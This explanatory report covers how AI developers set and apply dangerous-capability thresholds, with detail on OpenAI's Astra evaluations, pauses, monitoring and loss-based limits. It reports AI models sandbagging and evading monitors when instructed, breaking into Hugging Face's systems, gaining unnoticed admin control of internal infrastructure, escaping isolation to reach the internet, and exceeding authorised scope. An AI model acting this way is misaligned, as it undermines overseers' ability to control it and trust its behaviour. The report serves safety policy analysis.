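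The second default makes sense when a missed danger is much more costly than an unnecessary safeguard. Suppose the safeguards cost C, and would prevent harm worth H if the model is dangerous. If p is the probability that it is, the safeguards are worth adding when

p > C/H

With safeguards that cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, a probability above 1% is enough. A developer can therefore have good reason to add them while believing that the model is probably harmless. (In practice nobody knows p or H at all precisely, but the ratio shows why "cannot rule out" can be a sensible standard.)

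Ruling out that a model has reached a threshold also depends on the model doing its best in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing when testers instructed it to. OpenAI did not find that Astra did this without being instructed to. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model has this ability.

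### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for the range in which tests show neither low nor high risk, and its example is biology. By February 2026, its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly and easily. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low, but the results weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question.

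Anthropic planned to add its own safeguards if a model reached a threshold, and hoped to then use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. But it found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. It could still take its own precautions despite the uncertainty, but it had only "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

This account is plausible, although the formula above doesn't fully explain it. Safeguards for ten companies cost about ten times as much as safeguards for one, but they may also prevent about ten times as much harm, so the probability that justifies them needn't be higher. The difference more likely arises because a company can act on its own doubts, while a government that imposes costs on unwilling companies usually has to show them why.

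Anthropic also names two other causes: a political climate opposed to regulation, and requirements at higher levels that one company can hardly meet alone. For the second, it cites RAND, which wrote in a report on protecting model weights that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Because all three causes were present at once, it is hard to say how much difference better evidence would have made. Anthropic's explanation also supports the decision it was announcing, to stop promising the strictest measures unilaterally.

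### What ruling out looked like for Astra in biology

For the High level in biology, OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared the scores with indicative thresholds based on how well human experts did. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, it also calculated an upper bound by counting every refusal as a success.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
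|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that experts gain from practice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed two of the thresholds on its unadjusted scores and three on its adjusted scores. The third test has 60 questions, so the difference between the unadjusted 63.3% and the adjusted 90% comes from 16 questions that Astra declined to answer fully. It is impossible to tell from those refusals how many it would have got right. OpenAI treated the model as High "precautionarily" and said further laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

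Some of the scores had risen sharply from earlier models. OpenAI attributes this mostly to its safety training, because Astra refused more often and the adjusted score counts refusals as successes. If that is right, a company that acted on the rise alone would have mistaken what was mostly an increase in caution for an increase in capability.

To assess whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI tried to rule out the ability to help an expert design a new biological threat. It reasoned that a model with this ability should be good at certain narrower predictions, such as how changing a protein affects its function. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four tests OpenAI chose for this. On one, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, nearly the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On another, even a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45 against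 a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology.

An easy quiz could not support this argument, and using unpublished laboratory data reduces the risk that Astra had seen the answers. The argument's weak point is the choice of thresholds. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says most were difficult to set. For the three new tests, it relied on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, in one case, a statistical baseline. An older test, which OpenAI is now retiring, had a more basic flaw, because some interim versions of the model could work out how many of the options were correct from the name of a variable in the test software.

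SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also got mixed results. Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on one knowledge test and worse on another, but it was better at carrying out longer tasks. When reproducing biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol.

### Astra's cyber ability: from suspicion to designation

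The decision on cyber capability took much less time. In the first days of August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of Astra, then still in development, showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day without publishing any scores.

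OpenAI ran more tests over the following weeks. One of the first was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated, because the flaws are public and the model may have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to take control.

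To check whether Astra was mostly recalling known flaws from its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public after that data ended. Astra still took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days, flaws that nobody had reported before and that it therefore could not have remembered.

Other tests also showed large gains over Sol:

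| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking software similar to what OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long simulated attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

OpenAI ran the first two tests, and Irregular, a security company, ran the others. The gap in raw numbers was smallest on the long simulated attacks, but reliability still rose substantially, with Astra's average success rate up 32 percentage points to 59%.

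The evidence closest to the threshold came from tests on real products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break into it. They let Astra run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants but gave it no further guidance. After 29 hours it had a working attack. The experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system and gained full control of the system within 12 hours.

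On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. That threshold requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, or new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given a general goal. OpenAI had detailed results for one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges.

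The two sets of results may differ because the testers gave Astra different amounts of time and help, or because they meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI responded to the doubt by choosing more safeguards. Its designation is therefore a judgement that goes somewhat beyond the results, though with far less room for doubt than in biology. Much of the zone of ambiguity exists because testers can safely watch a model break into a real browser in a laboratory but can't safely watch a novice make a real weapon. In biology, they have to rely on substitutes such as quizzes and harmless experiments.

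### What OpenAI paused and what continued

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework required the company to have safeguards in place while developing a Critical model, regardless of its release plans, and to halt development until it had specified adequate ones. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards in place. Another Axios article, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

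The pauses had two separate causes. In July, during a cyber test, OpenAI models other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some training to secure its research systems. It then paused further work because of what Astra might be able to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the September announcement give the details.

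| Work | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's | OpenAI paused it for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Paused from 7 August until it complied; a significant amount was still paused on 18 August |
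| Astra training and tests that met the rules | Continued |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

Development of Astra slowed but never completely stopped. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on when the framework required a halt. If it required one as soon as OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, all work on Astra should have stopped on 7 August until the company had specified its safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it published its new security rules that day and paused whatever did not comply. If the framework required a halt only once the model had reached the Critical level, the halt would have started on 1 September. By then the safeguards were largely in place, and the largest run had restarted four days earlier.

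The gap matters because in most decisions so far, developers have concluded only that they could not rule out having reached a threshold. A developer that adds safeguards when it is unsure but halts only when it is sure may never apply its framework's strictest requirement in time. In this case, 25 days passed between the first announcement and the designation, and training that met the rules continued throughout.

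To safeguard Astra, OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted its network access and encrypted the stored copies of the model. It also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, including during training. Under the August rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

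*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. The article also noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Three months later, Anthropic delayed one of its own training runs.

### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It argued that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, both from attackers misusing the model and from the model taking unauthorised harmful actions.

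To protect against attackers, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, put automated filters around it, and looked for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations. On a set of prompts designed to get around the refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still could not rely on refusals alone, because a determined attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. This isn't an estimate of the actual risk, because real attempts aren't independent and the figure leaves out the filters.

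OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers got access first, followed by security professionals in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under the programme's safeguards. Much of the protection therefore depends on checking who the users are and keeping attackers from stealing their accounts.

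OpenAI addressed the risk of unauthorised actions by citing Astra's better behaviour in tests. Engineers took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and added tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that having no failures in such tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

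Other findings weakened the case for release. During testing, an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff did not notice immediately, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI extended its monitoring to outside users of Astra's tools, but acknowledged that the system may miss misbehaviour or step in too late.

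Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff give the Safety Advisory Group one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on how well the safeguards work. In Astra's case, OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient and published a summary of the safeguards report, leaving out details that could help attackers. That is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders can more easily check whether Astra is dangerous than whether OpenAI has contained the danger. Chief executive Sam Altman said that the model also went through a voluntary White House review and that officials asked for no changes to its safety measures.

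### Whether a benchmark jump decided any of these cases

No published decision was based on a jump in a single score. Anthropic made its decision on Claude Opus 4 because tests could no longer show that the risk was low, and a model can reach that point gradually. OpenAI based Astra's designation on several benchmarks and the attacks on real products. It discounted the most striking result, a perfect score on ExploitBench, because of possible contamination.

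The closest case is the rise from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag challenges. It led OpenAI to prepare for models at the High level, but the company applied that label only to a later model. By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using the test for cyber thresholds because scores were too close to the maximum. A trigger tied to the test could have gone off once, at the High level, but could not then have detected the Critical level.

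A jump may still have raised the first suspicion about Astra. OpenAI reached its 6 August conclusion after only a few days of new results, and later tests showed big differences from Sol. On the test with 22 software targets, two equally capable models would differ as much as Astra and Sol did less than 1% of the time. OpenAI slowed down to investigate because of the early results, and waited for better evidence before making a final judgement. That is a sound way to use a surprising score if the developer tests early enough. OpenAI caught the change before release, but Astra was already in use inside the company.

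### Reviews at every stage, and a model held back for its behaviour

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited access to the internet, although OpenAI had tried to isolate it. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI was responding to what the model had done, so it did not need to decide which capability threshold the model had reached.

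The same was true of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor that OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released the earlier Astra even though it had reached the Critical level in cyber, so greater ability alone would not explain the decision to shelve its successor. OpenAI later confirmed that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

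Under the stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI described in November, the protections change as a model gets wider access. During research, the main protection is containment in isolated environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees can connect the model to the internet and to the company's messages and code. Containment then protects less, so OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on tests of the model's behaviour. Before external deployment, it also has to guard against misuse by a very large number of outside users.

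OpenAI also built a control system that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The August rules allowed an hour for raising and checking an alert, so any delay will mostly come from people deciding whether to give the order.

Reviews at each stage cover dangers that a threshold can miss, because a model that ignores its limits fails the review whatever its scores, but thresholds are still needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November for the next version of Astra, still assesses High and Critical abilities, and it separates the tests used for those judgements from tests included only for information.

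The reviews also leave the decision with OpenAI. That month the company signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI examining, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against the company and whether monitors would notice if they did. Apollo can publish its conclusions, even unfavourable ones, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not get the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

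## Safety margins and triggers based on compute or loss

A safety margin is the distance between the level at which a developer starts to act and the capability threshold. It gives staff time to finish their tests and build safeguards, and it allows for tests that underestimate the model's capabilities. Developers have measured the margin in compute, test scores and months. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry use loss to define shared limits.

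### Anthropic's 6-fold margin

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, expressed the safety margin in effective compute. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities after every 4-fold increase, even during a training run, and at least every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design tests that would be triggered while a model's effective compute was still 6-fold below the level of concern.

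The 6-fold safety margin was larger than the 4-fold test interval because tests take time. Suppose a model is just over 6-fold below the dangerous level at one test and sets off no alarm. At the next test, when compute has grown 4-fold, it is only about 1.5-fold below that level. If the run uses its chips at a constant rate and reaches the second test on day 60, it will reach the dangerous level on about day 90, which gives staff about a month to get the results and respond.

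The policy also allowed for elicitation by counting an ability as present if post-training could bring it out for less than 1% of the cost of the original training. One percent of the compute used to train Llama 3 70B (6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) is nearly three times what OpenAI used to train the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

In October 2024, version 2.0 dropped the 6-fold margin. Anthropic would run its full tests when a model had gained 4-fold or more in effective compute, as judged by automated tests in the relevant areas, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Staff would also informally forecast how much the results might improve before the next full round of tests.

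How much can change in three or six months depends on the pace of progress. The table uses Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which effective compute grows 9-fold.

| Pace of progress | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| Twice normal | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Five times normal | 16-fold | 243-fold |

Six months at the normal pace uses up only half of a 6-fold margin, but six months at twice that pace exceeds it. The 4-fold rule adjusts to the pace, but at five times the normal pace a new round of tests would be due about every six and a half weeks, and staff would have to notice that the pace had changed.

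Anthropic writes in its current policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Nobody can measure a 6-fold margin below a threshold until someone can say which result marks that threshold. For automated AI research, at least, Anthropic suggests gaining time another way, by adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for less demanding safeguards.

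### Google's alert thresholds

Google sets its margin case by case. Each critical capability level has an alert threshold meant to flag a model that might reach that level before Google's next full assessment. Staff may base this threshold on test results, expert opinion or other information. The less often Google tests, the lower the alert threshold has to be.

Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. For later versions, staff check at the end of each post-training run whether the model has gained meaningful new abilities. They look at its size, its origins and its scores on general benchmarks, and may rerun some of the automated tests for dangerous abilities. If the gains could undermine the earlier argument that the risk was acceptable, they repeat the full assessment. Google also tries to test models with the tools and extra computing that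 later products are likely to give them, which builds part of the safety margin into the test.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts inside and outside the company estimate how close it is to the critical level, and Google plans a response, which usually means adding safeguards. But if the experts judge that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. It can also tighten the threshold or test more often if progress is so fast that the margin is too small.

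There is a good reason to allow the first kind of change. Suppose the alert threshold is 40% on a quiz about laboratory work, and a model that scores 45% turns out to be of little use to novices. If the threshold stays at 40%, every later model will trigger the alert, which will then carry no information. Google might therefore raise it to 60%. But if the next model gains 35 points, it will score 80%, and the higher threshold will have given no warning before then. Google would also be making this decision just after learning that its product may need expensive safeguards. An outside expert could check the decision more easily if Google published both thresholds and the evidence for the change.

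### How wide a margin has to be

The right width depends on how quickly success rises with compute. A simple model can show this. Suppose a task has L steps, and the chance of getting each one right is exp(−k/C^α), where C is training compute and k and α are constants. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is

S = exp(−L × k/C^α)

This is the curve that Hu and colleagues used for repeated sampling, with compute in place of model size. The constant α determines how quickly errors become rarer as compute grows.

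Longer tasks need more compute, but their curves are no steeper when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The slope at any point is

α × S × ln(1/S)

which depends on the current success rate S and on α, but not on L. Doubling the number of steps just moves the whole curve to the right, by a factor of 2 in compute if α = 1 and about 10 if α = 0.3. This may seem to contradict the earlier finding that exact-match scores rise more steeply for longer answers. That finding plotted scores against the accuracy of each token. Accuracy itself improves more and more slowly as it approaches 100%, and in this model the two effects cancel out.

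A developer whose model completes a task 5% of the time might therefore have a lot of warning or very little. With 4-fold more compute, the success rate would rise to 14% if α = 0.3 and to 47% if α = 1. To get from a success rate S₁ to a higher one S₂, compute has to grow by a factor of

(ln S₁ / ln S₂)^(1/α)

The table shows how much more compute it would take to reach a success rate of 50%.

| Success rate now | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
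|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 550-fold | 44-fold | 6.6-fold |
| 5% | 130-fold | 19-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 10% | 55-fold | 11-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 20% | 17-fold | 5.4-fold | 2.3-fold |

The same formula can convert Anthropic's old margin into a test score. If 50% success counts as dangerous, a model with one-sixth of the compute needed to reach that level would succeed 31% of the time if α = 0.3, 18% if α = 0.5 and 1.6% if α = 1. With α = 1, the model would have about a one in five chance of failing every task in a 100-task test. A fixed multiple of compute is therefore hard to use without an estimate of α for the ability being tested.

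One such estimate comes from the GPT-3 family's scores on three-digit addition. OpenAI trained those models on the same amount of text, so their compute grew in proportion to their parameters. Scores rose from 1% for the model with 6.7 billion parameters to 8% for the one with 13 billion, which implies an α of about 0.9. At that value, a model trained with one-sixth of the compute needed to score 50% would score about 3%, which a test of ordinary size could detect. But this estimate comes from one arithmetic task, and no one has published a comparable figure for making a weapon or attacking a network.

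In this simplified model, every step is equally hard and independent of the others, errors disappear entirely with enough compute, and the training method stays fixed. The model also leaves out the possibility of a person correcting the AI's mistakes, and with that help an AI with a low success rate could be dangerous much earlier.

### What post-training gains and sudden transitions do to the margin

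An improvement in post-training acts like a sudden increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed helped more than a 5-fold increase in compute would. In the model above, a technique equivalent to a 5-fold increase raises a success rate of 5% to 16% if α = 0.3 and to 55% if α = 1, with no further pretraining. The developer may discover such a technique a month after the test, or a customer may discover it after release.

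A margin has to cover everything that can happen before the safeguards are ready, and these factors multiply. Anthropic's 6-fold margin allowed for 4-fold growth between tests and 1.5-fold growth while staff ran them. If a later technique could add another 5-fold, the margin should be

4 × 1.5 × 5 = 30-fold

With α at 0.9, a model 30-fold below the 50% level would complete the task about 4 times in 10 million attempts, too rarely for any ordinary test to detect. With α at 0.3, a model equally far below that level would succeed 15% of the time. A wide margin is therefore easiest to apply when ability rises slowly, which is when developers need it least. When ability rises fast, developers need a warning sign other than successes on the task, such as results with hints or the probability that a model assigns to an expert's next step.

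The calculation doesn't work for a real transition. Suppose a model can't do a task at all until it forms an internal mechanism at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that it then succeeds 60% of the time. A developer that tests at 3 × 10²⁴ and again at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 4-fold interval, will measure 0% and then 60%. Testing after every 1.5-fold increase would have given no warning before the transition, because the score would have stayed at 0% until then. It would only have shortened the time during which the developer had a dangerous model without knowing it.

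Some of the abilities that Hu and colleagues tested fall between these cases. Their success rates increasingly outpaced the fitted curve, so a margin calculated from the early results would be too narrow. In cybersecurity, OpenAI avoids this error by preparing for each new model as though it could reach the next level, which doesn't require an estimate of α.

### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and a 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*).

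The European threshold still applies, and companies whose models cross it must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP. It counts the compute spent on later fine-tuning. Both laws use their thresholds to decide which models companies must check for danger, not to mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

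Compute works well as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the number of parameters and training tokens, and a model can't lower it by performing badly on a test. A regulator could check the developer's figure against its chips and electricity bills.

The weakness of a compute trigger is that the same compute produces a more capable model every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, as in Anthropic's example, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will match one that would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ two years earlier. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far less. If California counts compute in the same way, most of those models fall below the state's threshold, even though Anthropic applies its strongest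 biological safeguards to some of them.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access to AI systems and conclude that compute should set a system's minimum tier but not its maximum. A regulator would put a system in the highest tier that any of their criteria indicates. A model trained with a lot of compute would start in a high tier, but one trained with little compute could also be placed there because of its results on tests of dangerous abilities, its autonomy or its intended use. This avoids the worst error, which is to treat a small training run as evidence of safety.

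Anthropic proposed a variant in June 2026, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Its rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) explains that the financial conditions are meant to capture very large developers. They also make it harder to escape the rules by training more efficiently, because a company can't easily hide a billion-dollar research budget. But a small company with an unusually efficient method would not be covered.

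### OpenAI's proposal for limits based on loss

Loss measures the result of training rather than the resources used, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

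Eight days later, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman endorsed the approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations to define a series of capability thresholds. They say the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitoring, because OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they became more capable. The post gives no number for any threshold.

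Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's own models, measured on the company's internal code. The figures are averages per token:

| Loss | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities that OpenAI expects but can't name |

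The last row contains the strongest argument for the proposal. A threshold in biology or cyber works only for a danger that somebody has already thought of and can test for. Pachocki argues that surprising abilities arise mainly from progress in pretraining, so a limit on loss could make developers stop and investigate before they know what to test for. He adds that benchmarks become too easy within a few years, whereas loss has remained informative since GPT-2.

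Unlike calendar intervals, a limit on loss also accounts for faster research. Pachocki thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce a rapid series of discoveries about pretraining, much as OpenAI's models recently did in mathematics. Under a three-month rule, several generations of progress might then pass between tests. Under a limit on loss, the developer would reach the limit sooner and have to stop, whether people or machines had made the discoveries. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's losses in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from automation.

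### What the loss figures leave out

The evidence that particular abilities arrive at particular losses is thin. The mathematical results began when OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, but that is one upgrade at one company, and newer models usually have better post-training too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz asks how much of the correlation exists only because everything in AI improves over time. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the AI companies, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki himself says much the same. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a place to stop and check, without evidence that danger begins there.

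The most serious omission is everything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家 reports how he compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

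| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index at almost the same loss, because reinforcement learning produced most of the gain. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

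Pachocki had already acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning raises ability without lowering loss, and OpenAI proposes to combine loss with other evaluations. Kaplan's figures are therefore mainly evidence against using loss alone. A combined rule still needs a way to handle disagreement between the measures. For example, if the limits were a loss of 0.89 and an index score of 145, GPT-4.5 and o3 would both trigger a rule that required crossing only one limit, but neither would trigger a rule that required crossing both.

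Kaplan also fears that developers would respond to a limit on pretraining by relying more on reinforcement learning. That could make models less safe, because a model trained with flawed rewards may learn to maximise its score instead of doing the task. He notes that in Anthropic's automated tests, misalignment scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. As Kaplan concedes, this is weak evidence that larger models are safer, because models have also become better at recognising tests.

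### Comparing and checking the figures

Developers split text into tokens in different ways, and loss per token depends on the split. Suppose two models read the same 4,000 bytes of code. One divides it into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 nats per token, while the other divides it into 800 tokens and has a loss of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 800 nats, so they predict the code equally well, although the first appears to be much better. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte:

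bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

This gives 0.29 for both models. The same issue might affect OpenAI's own curve, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Some readers doubt that the published figures correct for the change. If the new tokenizer produces 10% fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, equal losses per token would hide an improvement of about 10%. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a broader worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of data.

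Loss per byte still depends on the test text. Lourie and colleagues found that changing the validation data could reverse which of two groups of models looked better. OpenAI's internal code probably favors models trained on a lot of similar code, and Pachocki admits that loss on that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Developers could avoid part of the problem by agreeing on limits for each company's own series of models, without comparing companies directly.

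Someone also has to check that developers keep to a limit. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom, a Greek technology site. Microsoft has shown that a partial check is possible. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 base model on the same data with the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Microsoft ran the test itself, so the check wasn't independent. If developers published the test text, models could be trained on it, which would lower their loss without making them more capable. An independent body could solve both problems by keeping the text secret and running the tests, provided that developers gave it access to their base models.

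Even a perfectly comparable figure would be hard to turn into a safety margin, because nobody knows how much of the loss is unavoidable. Pachocki warns that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Under the scaling formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, with its corrected constants, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks roughly as 1/C^0.18, where C is compute, if developers divide compute well between parameters and tokens. Reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would then take about 4 times more compute if the floor is 0.50, 14 times if it is 0.60 and 80 times if it is 0.65. The same reduction could therefore take less than one generation of models or almost two. These figures are only illustrative, because the exponent comes from other text.

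Outside researchers have welcomed the proposal despite these problems. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit. A colleague, writing in a personal capacity, doubted that it was exactly the right measure but considered it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from efficiency. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that the proposal does not specify the milestone for passing the limit, how to measure it or who would verify it. These omissions may matter more than the choice of metric. If developers agreed to stop at 0.70 but each decided for itself when its monitoring was good enough, each could resume whenever it wanted.

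### Anthropic's alternatives and the proposed legislation

Kaplan favours a combination of measures over a single limit on loss. Developers would test finished models on broad benchmarks, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up their research. They would also let outside auditors work inside the company, and wait for a period before using a new model to develop its successor. He accepts OpenAI's concern that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But he thinks separate monitoring models can still catch specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as tampering with an evaluation, if developers make those models stronger too.

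Direct tests measure dangerous capabilities more closely than loss does, but they again face the problems of elicitation and of models that recognise tests. The waiting period avoids both problems because it applies whatever the scores are, but for the same reason, developers can't use it to decide when to wait longer.

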